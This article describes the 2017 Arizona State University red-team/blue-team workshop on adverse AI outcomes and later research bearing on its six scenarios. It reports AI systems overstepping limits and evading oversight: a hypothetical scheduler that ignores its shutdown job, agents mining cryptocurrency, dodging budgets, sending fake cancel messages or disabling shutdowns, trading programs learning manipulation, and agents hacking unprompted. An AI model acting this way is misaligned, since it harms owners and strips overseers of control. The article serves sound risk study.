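# The 2017 Arizona State University workshop on adverse AI outcomes

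## How the workshop was organised and run

"Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes" was a workshop on how artificial intelligence (AI) might cause serious harm. It took place at Arizona State University in Tempe from 24 to 26 February 2017. The participants worked through six imagined disasters, which ranged from the manipulation of stock markets to a war started because of a false signal. For each disaster, one panel argued for making it worse and another for preventing it. The university's Origins Project, a programme of academic workshops and public events, hosted the workshop. The physicist Lawrence Krauss directed the programme. It began in 2009, and its workshops had covered the origin of life, gravity, xenophobia and climate change, as Krauss (2017) recalled in a letter that June.

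The panels took their names from military and computer-security practice, in which an organisation tests its defences by having a red team act as the enemy and a blue team defend. The Tempe workshop used the terms more loosely. The red team looked for ways to make a bad outcome more damaging, longer-lasting or harder to stop, while the blue team looked for ways to prevent the same outcome, detect it early or reduce the damage. The teams attacked no real systems, and two of the six scenarios involved no enemy. The organisers used the term "adverse outcomes" to cover harm whether or not anyone had intended it.

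Krauss organised the workshop with Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who managed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute concerned with threats to human survival, listed all three as organisers. Tallinn and Elon Musk, the Tesla co-founder, funded the workshop, according to the University of Michigan's *AI* (2017), a notice based on press coverage. Krauss named the same two funders in June and added that Musk had been unable to attend. Tallinn also served on two red teams and spoke at a public debate. Three other participants came from institutes he had co-founded, the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute.

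Most of the available information about the workshop's method comes from the organisers' own documents. On Monday 20 February, Amelia Huggins, the Origins Project's executive director, emailed the participants a letter signed by Horvitz, Tallinn and Krauss. The letter is reproduced in Krauss and Huggins (2017), *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop*. She sent with it a list of participants and a 20-page briefing, the ASU Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which sets out the scenarios and the teams. The US Justice Department later released these documents among its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, to whom Krauss had forwarded the letter. It did so under a 2025 disclosure law, which the Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026) describes. A participant's name in the documents does not imply a tie to Epstein.

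### From homework to six topics

Before the workshop, participants submitted their own worst-case scenarios. According to Futurism's *Imagining AI's Doomsday*, these had to be realistic, based on existing technology and on what people could expect of AI over the next few decades. The dates in the briefing fit that rule. Its contributors expected autonomous cyber weapons (software that chooses and carries out attacks on computer networks without continuous human direction) in less than 15 years, while the slowest scenario, about medical advice, runs to 2050.

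The organisers then grouped the entries and other material, including their own reflections, into six areas, and chose one particular outcome in each. They conceded in their letter that some descriptions were more specific than others. For example, the briefing's pages on financial markets describe a general danger, while those on misdirected goals follow a single piece of software from installation to failure. For each area, the organisers named a chair and credited the people whose material they had used.

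| Topic | Chair | Contributors credited by name |
|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Michael Wellman | Wellman |
| Democracy, information and identity | Shahar Avin | Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, David McAllester, Horvitz |
| War and peace | Bart Selman | Horvitz, Musk, Stuart Russell |
| Cybersecurity | Kathleen Fisher | Fisher, John Launchbury, Ashish Kapoor, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin, Jeffrey Coleman |
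| Goals and inadvertent side effects | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Greg Cooper |
| Long-term societal influences | Gireeja Ranade | Ranade, Andrew Maynard, McAllester, Russell |

Every credit ends in "others" or similar wording. Some of the material came from people who were not in Tempe. Musk, McAllester and Russell are not on the list of participants, and the Cambridge centre thanked Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the wider AI safety community for help with its entries.

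Bloomberg's report on the workshop made the selection sound more competitive than the organisers' account did. According to the University of Michigan's *Wellman participates in AI doomsday prevention workshop*, which relays Bloomberg's report, participants devised worst cases and the organisers selected several, including Wellman's stock-market scenario. The organisers described merging entries and said they had chosen the chairs by their "sense for interests and backgrounds". They did not mention a reward for the best entry. In practice the two accounts nearly agree, because five of the six chairs led a session on a topic to which they had contributed. Judging by the contributors whom the organisers named, the exception was Selman, a Cornell computer scientist.

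### The participants and their teams

The ASU Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Scientific Workshop — Participant List*, as revised on the opening day, has 29 names. Twelve were from universities, including Wellman of Michigan, Fisher of Tufts and the Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek. Six were from institutes that study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future: three from the Cambridge centre, counting Tallinn, and one each from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Four were from Microsoft's research arm and one, Dario Amodei, was from OpenAI.

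Three participants worked for governments or military alliances: Launchbury for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon; Vinh Nguyen for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies; and Mauno Pihelgas for NATO's cyber defence centre. The remaining three came from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and Ledger Labs, a blockchain consultancy. The group was strong on computing and security, but nobody on the list represented a bank, an exchange or a financial regulator, although one session concerned markets. Nor did anyone represent a hospital or a health insurer, although medical care was the main example in another session.

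No head count settles how many people attended. The Michigan notice gives "some 40" and Krauss's June letter gives 40, but the letter adds little because its sentence matches the notice almost word for word and both probably draw on the same press report. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI February, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) put the group at "two to three dozen", which agrees with the list. Staff, guests and observers may account for the difference.

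The organisers told participants by letter that each would serve on teams for two of the six outcomes, and the team sheet at the front of the briefing nearly matches this. If a chair counts as a place, 26 of the 29 people had two places, Wilczek had three, and Kapoor and Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin* had one each. Every panel had four or five members, and every chair also sat on a panel in somebody else's session. There were twelve panels with overlapping members, so *Futurism*'s description of 40 people split into two teams is wrong.

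Six people had places on both the red (attacking) and blue (defending) sides. Launchbury and Nguyen, for instance, both officials with a professional interest in network defence, were to defend in the session on war and attack in the session on cybersecurity. Others stayed on one side throughout. Members of the existential-risk institutes were mostly assigned to develop the adverse scenarios, with nine of their ten panel places on the red side. The search for remedies fell largely to people from universities, Microsoft and OpenAI, who held 21 of the 26 blue places. The organisers gave no reason for this split beyond participants' interests and backgrounds. The sheet shows only the plan, which the panels may have changed on the day.

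### What each side had to do

The organisers asked red members to prepare ideas for "increasing the cost, duration, or inability to address the outcome". The last category included mechanisms or arguments that would lower the chance of anyone disrupting the outcome. A red panel could therefore assume the disaster would happen and concentrate on why it would be bad and why it would last.

Blue members had the opposite task, which the organisers described in more detail. They were to consider how to prevent the outcome, make it less likely, and limit the harm if it occurred anyway. They could propose technical mechanisms and designs, as well as policies, best practices, regulation and treaties. The organisers also asked them to identify early evidence that could alert people to the danger while there was still time to gather resources and change designs or policies. This request is the most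 practical part of the instructions, because outsiders can look for the warning signs afterwards.

Neither side had to estimate how probable its scenario was. The blue team was to make the outcome less likely and the red team was to make it harder to disrupt, and they could do this without agreeing on the probability. The exercise could therefore identify weaknesses and remedies, but it had no procedure for ranking the six dangers.

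### The timetable

Most participants had one hour of scheduled preparation. The letter went out four days before the opening, and the organisers asked the chairs to share their overview presentations with their teams by Thursday evening if possible. The six teams met for 30 minutes each on Friday, in the late morning and early afternoon, one after another so that people with two assignments could attend both meetings. Groups could meet again after dinner.

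The sessions filled Saturday and Sunday morning. Each began with a 10-minute presentation by the chair, followed by 15 minutes of comments from the blue panel, 15 minutes from the red panel, and 45 minutes of open discussion among all the participants. Each session lasted 85 minutes, and all six took eight and a half hours. In a panel of four, each speaker had less than four minutes, which is enough to raise a point but not to develop a plan of attack or defence in detail. Open discussion took up four and a half hours, more than half of the total.

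Blue members spoke first so that red members could explain why the proposed defences would fail. Blue members could reply only in the open discussion, where they had to share the time with everyone else.

The workshop was a structured debate, and its results were the considered opinions of the people present. Participants' institutes described it in different terms. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) called it "red team/blue team exercises", and a Machine Intelligence Research Institute newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute republished, described red-team attackers pitted against defenders. The Future of Life Institute's own newsletter was more accurate, reporting that teams for "chaos and order" had "debated in exploratory and constructive dialogue". The organisers thanked the participants for joining an "experiment". The first two descriptions suggest a wargame, in which players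 make decisions in turn, an umpire or a set of rules determines what each decision leads to, and the players must then cope with the new situation. The timetable in Tempe had no moves of that kind, no simulated clock and no scoring. A red panel could assert that a defence would fail, but nothing in the procedure tested the assertion, and no side could win.

### The public debate

Alongside the workshop, the Origins Project held a public "Great Debate" titled "The Future of Artificial Intelligence – Who's in Control?". It took place in the university's Gammage Auditorium at 7 p.m. on the Saturday, after the full day of sessions. ASU News' *Will we control artificial intelligence or will it control us?* listed the three organisers, Krauss, Horvitz and Tallinn, as the panel. Tickets cost between $12 and $45 and were free for the university's students. Krauss said beforehand that the purpose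 was "not to generate fear of the future", since AI could be a boon, but to look realistically at where the technology stood and where it might go.

Great Debates were the Origins Project's signature events, and Krauss usually linked them to its scientific workshops. In his June letter he conflated the debate with the workshop, giving the debate the workshop's title and its 40 participants. He also wrote that a foundation called Enhanced Education helped fund the debate, along with Musk and Tallinn. Because he conflated the two events, his account does not show how the three funders split the costs of the closed sessions and the public evening.

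## The four scenarios of attack and conflict

In the first four scenarios, someone uses AI against someone else, or a government wrongly believes that someone has. Their length in the ASU Origins Project's briefing ranges from one page on markets to nearly five on cybersecurity. Only the pages on democracy and cybersecurity contain dates.

### Financial markets

Wellman chaired the first session, and the page he contributed to begins with why traders automated so early. Exchanges run over networks with well-defined interfaces and produce data faster than people can read it. Whoever reacts first makes money, so firms have a strong incentive "to take slow humans out of the decision loop". The profits can also pay for a great deal of talent and engineering.

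Manual market manipulation was already common in 2017. One well-known form is spoofing, in which a trader places orders without intending to fill them, so that others misread supply or demand. The contributors expected automation to make such attacks faster and larger, and adaptive software to keep evading known detection methods. In the worst case, markets would stop performing their basic economic functions, though the contributors gave no date for this. The organisers asked the teams which costly outcomes to expect and when, how to keep markets working, and how adversaries might defeat those efforts. The suggested reading was a paper on ethics that Wellman had co-written and *The Fear Index*, Robert Harris's 2011 thriller about a hedge fund's trading algorithm.

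Wellman later tested the claim about evasion. In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman simulated a spoofer who buys a share, posts large buy orders just below the best current bid to suggest demand, and then sells at the raised price. In one run the spoofer sold for 100,102, while a trader who made the same trades without the fake orders sold for 100,044. The researchers then trained one program to disguise the spoofer's orders as those of a market maker (a trader who continually offers to buy and sell) and another to detect the disguise. After each round the detector learned from the latest disguise, and the first program had to find a new one.

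| Strategy | Payoff | Effect on prices, relative to undisguised spoofing | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised spoofing | 411 | 100% | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 362 | 50% | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Same trading scheme without spoofing | 324 | 0% | – | – |

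The contributors were right that adaptive software could evade known detection methods, but in this experiment each disguise weakened the manipulation. From the second disguise onwards, the spoofer no longer earned significantly more than the trader who did not spoof. The retrained detector's perfect scores overstate how well it would work in practice, because it learned from labelled examples of every new disguise, which a real regulator would rarely have. The researchers used simulated orders because there are too few confirmed real ones. Wellman (2023) said in *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking* that he could not be sure evasion would always weaken manipulation.

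His testimony also covered AI that learns to manipulate markets by itself, a danger missing from the 2017 page, which was about people using AI to deceive. Wellman's group had since shown that an AI system could learn to manipulate a financial benchmark, a reference figure that other contracts depend on, when its only goal was profit. Much of the law on manipulation depends on intent, and Wellman said it was unclear how that would apply to an algorithm that had learned the practice on its own. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a similar result from another simulation, in which a profit-seeking trading program discovered spoofing as long as it could place and cancel orders.

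Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, showed that a program can learn to manipulate prices from how they respond to trades. In their simulated market, each trade moves the price in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.1, so large trades move the price less per unit than small ones. Buying one unit ten times raises the price ten times as much as buying one unit once, but selling ten units at once lowers it only about 1.26 times as much. A trader can therefore buy slowly, sell quickly and end with a profit and no shares, as long as the extra cost of trading fast is less than the gain. A program that learned by trial and error found profitable strategies without knowing the formula, even from limited data, when random price movements were moderate, but it failed when they were large. A conventional method, which had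 the right formula but had to estimate its parameters, also failed in the noisiest markets.

Trading programs can also harm a market without deceiving anyone. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that learned to keep their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement. That is a fair point about the word, but the simulated market was less efficient whatever the behaviour is called, and a law against secret agreements would not cover it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), Dou and Goldstein have since studied how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends.

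Trading agents could also endanger markets without deception or collusion. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that they could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting to the same signal in the same way (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). She also said that having a human approve every action was "unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned of both collusion and greater volatility (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

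All the experiments used simulated markets, and the officials were describing what could happen. How exposed real markets are depends on the kind of AI. Wellman told the Senate that trading firms' use of advanced AI was already pervasive, although the firms keep their methods secret. Agents that trade on their own initiative are newer, and St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that human traders consider them "a long way off". In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave language models legitimate trading tasks in a simulator. The only conduct alerts came from models trading with themselves, and one model refused every request to design a manipulative strategy. The mechanism Wellman described in 2017 is therefore well supported, but the collapse of a market's basic functions remains hypothetical.

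### Democracy, information and identity

Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre chaired the second session, which combined tailored persuasion with forgery. Software would collect data about people from their devices and accounts, infer what influences them and choose a sequence of messages to change their beliefs, preferably without their noticing. Synthetic audio, video and text would make the messages more believable. The contributors imagined that even a Wikipedia article might vary with the reader's nationality or political party.

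The ASU Origins Project's briefing includes a sample path in four steps:

1. Targeted advertising goes on making money for large online companies.
2. Newspapers, Wikipedia and other sources of information find that their income stagnates or falls.
3. More of these sources let media brokers customise their content in return for a share of advertising revenue.
4. Nobody properly oversees the billions of versions, which change hourly, and some political and pharmaceutical advertising does serious harm to a minority of its audience, especially less privileged people.

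The contributors called the result "no consensus reality", a society whose members no longer agree on basic facts and so cannot act together on a large scale. Nobody intends this result, which comes from the combined actions of companies with ordinary commercial motives. The last link is the weakest, because the fourth step describes harm to a minority of the audience and the contributors did not explain how that would become a general loss of agreed facts.

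They also worried about two longer-term risks. The owners of a propaganda system might lose control of it and come to believe its output. People might also adopt personal AI filters to protect themselves from manipulation, but the filters could pool information and become a means of controlling their users. The organisers asked the teams how to prevent content manipulation and identity theft, and which institutions could slow or detect the process. They suggested certified identities and fines as possible answers.

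Only one of the session's forecasts was precise enough to test. The contributors thought that by 2030 anyone would probably be able to produce a four-paragraph email that read as if a close friend had written it. This came true years early. Horvitz (2022) wrote in *On the Horizon* that people could direct language models "with ease" to produce persuasive writing, and ChatGPT's release that November gave the public such a model. Anyone with a few of a friend's old messages can now ask a chatbot to imitate the style. The forecast did not cover what the friend knows, such as shared memories or current plans, which an impostor still has to find out some other way.

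The contributors also called it "inevitable" that synthetic video would become indistinguishable from real video. Their reading list included Face2Face, a 2016 system that let an actor control another person's face in a video in real time. Horvitz returned to it in 2022, when he warned of interactive deepfakes that could impersonate someone throughout a video call. He doubted that detection could keep up, because one common way of making deepfakes trains a generator against a detector until the detector fails. Wang and Wellman's market experiment used a similar contest, but better disguise weakened the manipulation. Video forgers don't face this trade-off, because a more realistic fake is also more convincing.

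The evidence available in 2017 for the power of tailored persuasion was poor. The contributors wrote that algorithmic persuasion had "reportedly" helped to decide US presidential elections. Much of their reading list concerned Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign and had a strong incentive to exaggerate the effect of the persuasion it sold. The list included the company's own website and an article presenting the views of its chief executive, Alexander Nix.

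### War and peace

The third session, led by Bart Selman, concerned a war that starts by mistake. The ASU Origins Project's briefing traces it to two developments, each troubling alone and worse in combination. Armed forces compete to assess threats and respond faster, so they hand more of the sensing, planning and action to machines and leave less time for human oversight. Meanwhile, AI makes false signals easier to produce. In the scenario, a government under time pressure receives one or more signals about an adversary's actions or intentions and responds before anyone has checked them properly.

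The signal might be an error by a sensor or a program, or it might be a forgery, such as a fake statement from a leader or a fake attack, that a third party has planted to start a war between two other countries. The contributors added a variation in which one side believes it can use AI to defeat the other's sensors and weapons. That belief could be destabilising even if it were wrong, because a country that expects to defeat its opponent's sensors and weapons has more reason to strike first.

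No date was given. The organisers asked which norms, agreements, communication protocols and regulations could reduce the danger, and how to keep meaningful human control over the most important decisions.

In 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The contributors doubted that the Pentagon could meet this goal, for two reasons. Competition rewards the fastest and most effective weapon, and every pause for human judgment takes time. Even a commander who has the time may not understand how a system combined its sensor readings or why it recognised a pattern as a threat, so the commander's approval may mean little.

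These are good reasons, though the contributors read more into the directive than its text contains. They described it as seeking "meaningful human controls", a phrase close to the language of campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate" human judgment, which lets the level of judgment vary with the weapon and the situation, and the Pentagon kept that wording when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The directive also applies to weapons, while the scenario is mainly about leaders who believe a false signal. A government could follow the directive completely and its leaders could still order an attack because of a forgery.

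Horvitz, who served on this session's red team, later expanded on the part about forgery. His 2022 paper describes "compositional" deepfakes, in which a propagandist mixes several fakes with real and staged events to build a false history that persuades citizens or government leaders. A forgery meant to provoke a decision within the hour can succeed even if investigators expose it the next day, and it needs to mislead only a few people once.

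Horvitz's real example is a false claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. It appeared in an obscure place on YouTube in November 2021. On the day Russia invaded in February 2022, ten news sites under Russian control or influence cited it as an established finding. The case shows that propagandists plan false evidence around a war. But it did not depend on AI, and the claim served to justify an invasion rather than to trick a government into starting one.

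Breeden's remark about payments and trading is the closest parallel to the other half of the scenario. A bad decision there costs money, and she too concluded that people could not approve everything a fast automated system does. Banks can respond by limiting losses or halting trading. Two armed forces that distrust each other have no equivalent of a trading exchange that can stop both at once, so the organisers' question about communication protocols matters as much as the one about control of weapons.

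### Cybersecurity

The weapon in the fourth scenario fell outside even Directive 3000.09, which excluded systems for operations in cyberspace. Kathleen Fisher chaired the session. The contributors reasoned that attacks and responses would soon happen at computer speed, and that once one country had autonomous cyber weapons, the others would have to build their own or find new defences. Such a weapon would operate inside an isolated enemy network, out of contact with its owners for long periods, so it would have only partial information about its surroundings with which to decide when to act and what to damage.

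The makers of the cyber weapon would have good intentions, at least by their own country's standards. But a weapon that misjudged its situation could disable an air traffic control centre or a stock exchange, and criminals could use the same technology to rob banks or disrupt police investigations. The contributors considered deterrence, as with nuclear weapons, but thought that someone would probably have to use a cyber weapon to devastating effect before others feared it. Once the weapon was loose on the internet, removing it might be prohibitively expensive. They recommended off switches and limited lifetimes, but conceded that restricting such a weapon without making it useless was "likely a very hard problem".

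Defensive agents could cause trouble too. An agent might mistake an administrator's routine maintenance for an attack and block it. A wrong setting could lead it to "defend" someone else's computers, and two friendly agents might treat each other as enemies. An adversary who gained control of an agent could turn it against its owners. In the most extreme version, an international crisis or chance sets off many aggressive systems at once. The internet and the services that depend on it degrade badly, and recovery requires taking essential parts of society offline or building new infrastructure.

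Another version was about crime. In 2017 unskilled criminals attacked millions of computers in the hope that a few were vulnerable, while experts prepared attacks on particular victims. AI could give small groups the experts' abilities, and the proceeds of their attacks would pay for better tools. The organisers asked the teams for new designs to counter the main threats, ways to stop AI from helping attackers deceive people, and concrete best practices.

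The contributors forecast autonomous cyber weapons in less than 15 years, or before early 2032. They based this on the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest DARPA held in Las Vegas in August 2016, in which programs found and repaired weaknesses in their own software and exploited weaknesses in their opponents' software. The winning program then entered a tournament against human teams and came last. The contributors were not discouraged, because computers had also started out worse than people at chess and Go and then quickly overtaken them. The comparison is loose, because both games have fixed rules and a board that each player can see in full, while the weapon in the contributors' scenario has only "a worm's eye view" of the network around it.

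Events have nevertheless moved in the direction the workshop's contributors expected, and sooner than their time limit required. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked another organisation without human instruction, in what is known as the Hugging Face attack, according to *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* by Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk (not the Bank of England's Jonathan Hall). The attack meets the forecast's central condition, that no person directed it, about nine years after the workshop. It is still some way from the full scenario, in which a state builds a weapon for the purpose and then cannot remove it. The contributors had looked for the danger in military programmes and among criminals, but this attack came from a company's agents.

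Hall asked what regulators could do if something similar happened in the securities markets. Fraud law often requires scienter, meaning that the accused knew of the wrongdoing or intended it, and he asked what could replace this requirement if no person was behind the crime. Wellman had put much the same question to the Senate three years earlier about algorithms that learn to manipulate prices. Financial authorities also take the cyber threat seriously. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the latest advances an "OMG moment" as he highlighted the risk of financial crime (Hunt and Koopman, 2026, *Andrew Bailey*). The organisers had put markets and cybersecurity in separate sessions, but a single autonomous attack on an exchange would fall under both.

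## The two scenarios without an attacker

Nobody intends harm in the last two scenarios. In one, a program that a company installed to save time takes over the company's data centres. In the other, an AI medical adviser improves people's health for decades while they lose the ability to understand its decisions or do without them.

### The scheduler

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre chaired the fifth session, whose scenario rests on two theses set out in *The Superintelligent Will* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system could aim only to calculate the digits of pi. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis does not depend on whether a fully rational being would also be moral.

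The instrumental convergence thesis concerns goals that are useful for almost any final aim. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. The pi calculator will find more digits if nobody switches it off and if it has more computers, whether or not it values its own survival. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. He allowed that gathering resources might not be worthwhile for an agent that had no easy way to do it or faced equally powerful rivals.

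The ASU Origins Project's briefing applies both theses to an ordinary piece of software. A team at a large technology company installs a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, to decide which machine runs which job. The program receives the current load on each machine, the queue of jobs with their priorities, and past running times. Its loss, the number it learns to minimize, is the time jobs take, with high-priority jobs counting for more. The program does well in tests on a single cluster of machines, and the company introduces it more widely.

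A few months later the program runs short of memory. An engineer switches it from a fixed amount of computing capacity to load balancing, which spreads its work over other machines. The change looks like routine maintenance, but the program now assigns machines to its own computations as well as to users' jobs, and it starts creating more and more high-priority jobs for itself. In the last step, which the contributors labelled a "stretch", the engineers submit a job to shut the program down, but the program never assigns it to a machine. Staff have to switch off every server by hand, including some in remote places.

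The company had put hard limits on the program's resources. The contributors thought the program could get around them by gaining extra permissions, disguising its jobs as other people's or manipulating users.

### Would the loop start?

The program's only listed output is the assignment of jobs to machines. It also schedules its own optimisation processes, but this doesn't let it start new ones. The loop can begin only if the company lets the program create jobs or uses load-balancing software that starts another copy whenever the existing copies are overloaded. With such software, the loop can occur without an instrumental goal. A slow scheduler leads to more copies, which add to the load and so lead to still more copies. This is a familiar engineering fault, and a cap on the number of copies would stop it.

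If the program can create jobs, whether this reduces its loss depends on if the loss is a total or an average, which the contributors did not specify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one machine has two user jobs of priority 1, each taking 10 minutes. The program can add its own one-minute job with priority 10 and run it first.

| Invented case | User jobs finish after | Weighted total | Weighted average |
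|---|---|---|---|
| No extra job | 10 and 20 minutes | 30 | 15 |
| Extra job that does nothing useful | 11 and 21 minutes | 42 | 3.5 |
| Extra job that halves the running time of user jobs | 6 and 11 minutes | 27 | 2.25 |

If the loss is a total, a useless extra job increases it. A useful one can save as much as it adds, but a second would add at least 20, more than the 17 that the user jobs still contribute. A real data centre has many more user jobs and so more time to save, but the program would still stop adding jobs once another would add more to the total than it saved. A high priority would also be a disadvantage, because it makes the program's own jobs count for more.

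If the loss is an average, even a useless job improves it, although every user waits longer. On one machine the benefit soon runs out, because each added job finishes later than the one before. With thousands of machines, the new jobs could all finish within a minute and pull the average down as they filled the data centre. The contributors' runaway loop is therefore most plausible if the average is badly chosen. The program must also keep learning after installation and try creating jobs, and the benefit must come soon enough for the program to link it to those jobs.

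The shutdown step does not require self-preservation either, because the shutdown job may be waiting behind the program's own very high-priority jobs. If the loss includes only finished jobs, leaving the shutdown job unfinished forever adds nothing to it. If the loss includes waiting time, the loss from an urgent shutdown job grows every minute, and the program should run the job unless it can predict that being off would increase the loss more. The company could avoid the problem in either case by sending the stop command through a separate system.

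These gaps illustrate a general objection. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pointed out that an agent may not pursue something merely because it would help. Money would help him, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This reason for restraint hardly applies to a scheduler with only one objective. But Thorstad also argued that predictions of catastrophe require agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and losing a company's servers falls far short of that. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of survival does not imply that an agent will resist being switched off, without substantial further assumptions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, was more sympathetic. He found some truth in instrumental convergence but thought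 it might predict little, except about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Agents that took resources

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the closest real parallel to the scheduler, an AI agent in reinforcement-learning training. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud raised alarms about the training servers. The researchers at first suspected a wrong setting or an outside break-in, but later matched the alarms to the agent's actions. The agent had diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its tasks did not require it.

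As in the scenario, a learning program misused its owners' computers with no attacker involved. But the imagined scheduler takes computing power to improve itself, while this agent took it away from its own training. The researchers called the behaviour an instrumental side effect but did not show what goal the mining served.

Other agents have got around limits on a much smaller scale. In *RSIGym* (2026), a research agent found that it could use other AI models without the cost counting against its budget. A monitoring program alerted the researchers, who stopped the run after about six cents' worth of use. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI agents shared a real job scheduler whose permissions kept them from touching each other's jobs. Some sent fake system messages telling another agent to cancel its own work, though none tried to reconfigure the shared machines. The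 briefing's contributors had listed manipulating users as one way around a hard limit.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often agents do such things by giving ten models seven office-style computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using another account's computing quota or disabling a scheduled shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The paper also notes that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the shutdown resistance in earlier experiments.

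The contributors were therefore right that a program can take resources or evade a limit without anyone intending it. The evidence for a general drive to do so is weaker, because the behaviour was rare in the controlled test and varied greatly between models. None of these agents reproduced the self-reinforcing loop.

### AI-consult

Gireeja Ranade chaired the sixth session and supplied its main example, a medical adviser called AI-consult. The danger is disempowerment, in which people gradually lose the ability to understand and decide matters that AI systems have come to handle.

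AI-consult begins as a device in the consulting room. It listens to the conversation, checks the patient's records and the doctor's past successes and failures, and gives advice. Its makers discover that when it speaks aloud, like a colleague, consultations are more efficient, patients are more satisfied and results are better. Doctors are overstretched, insurers pay fewer claims while keeping premiums high, and the government gets better public health at lower cost.

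Some older providers and insurers lose business, so they lobby for restrictions and join groups that oppose automation, arguing that AI-consult harms human dignity and jobs. Their campaign fails because the savings and health benefits are so large.

By 2030 the system can read body language and draw on genetic, financial and legal records, shopping habits and social media. Doctors resist handing over data about themselves until court cases show that analysing their physical and mental state could have prevented deaths. New laws then make access compulsory. AI-consult's treatments are now far better than those of human doctors, but experts can't follow its reasoning. When patients die because of its decisions, the courts rule that the benefits to humanity far outweigh the risks to individuals.

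By 2040 AI-consult has begun to change patients' behaviour and beliefs, using the kinds of nudges that public-health officials used in the early 2000s. Nobody is sure whether its designers built in this ability or it emerged on its own. Objections fail because obesity, stress and infant mortality are falling. By 2050 its successors govern health care and ways of life across the United States and much of the world, and most people live "longer, healthier and happier lives".

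Each decision is easy to defend at the time. A legislator who kept doctors' data private would be accepting avoidable deaths, and a judge who banned an opaque system would be denying patients the best treatment available. But the decisions build on one another. Once the courts have accepted treatment that nobody can explain, it is harder to object to nudges that are just as opaque.

A real tool, also named AI Consult, has since taken some of the early steps. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.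 Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

In the first version, clinicians had to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run in the background on every visit and required clinicians to acknowledge its most serious warnings. This was the kind of sensible change that Ranade's scenario describes. But clinicians still made the final decision, and they seem to have learned from the tool, since the share of visits that began with a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

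### Why a healthier society might be worse off

The 2050 outcome is adverse partly because people have lost control over their own lives, even if the system treats them well. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this loss of control with an adviser that can only talk. A person follows its advice in a share ε of decisions. In the next period the share becomes (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where η is how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With invented values of 10% a year for η and 2% for δ, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice in about 60% of decisions after ten years, and the share levels off at about 83%.

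Oberman defined a person's power as the best result they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. Relying more on the adviser can lower this guarantee even if the adviser never abuses its position, which fits the republican idea that a person is unfree when subject to someone else's arbitrary will. His measure of overall loss includes a credit for a benevolent adviser, so someone can get good results while becoming less able to secure them alone, much like patients in 2050. The model leaves out people who use advice to form better plans of their own, as the Nairobi clinicians appear to have done.

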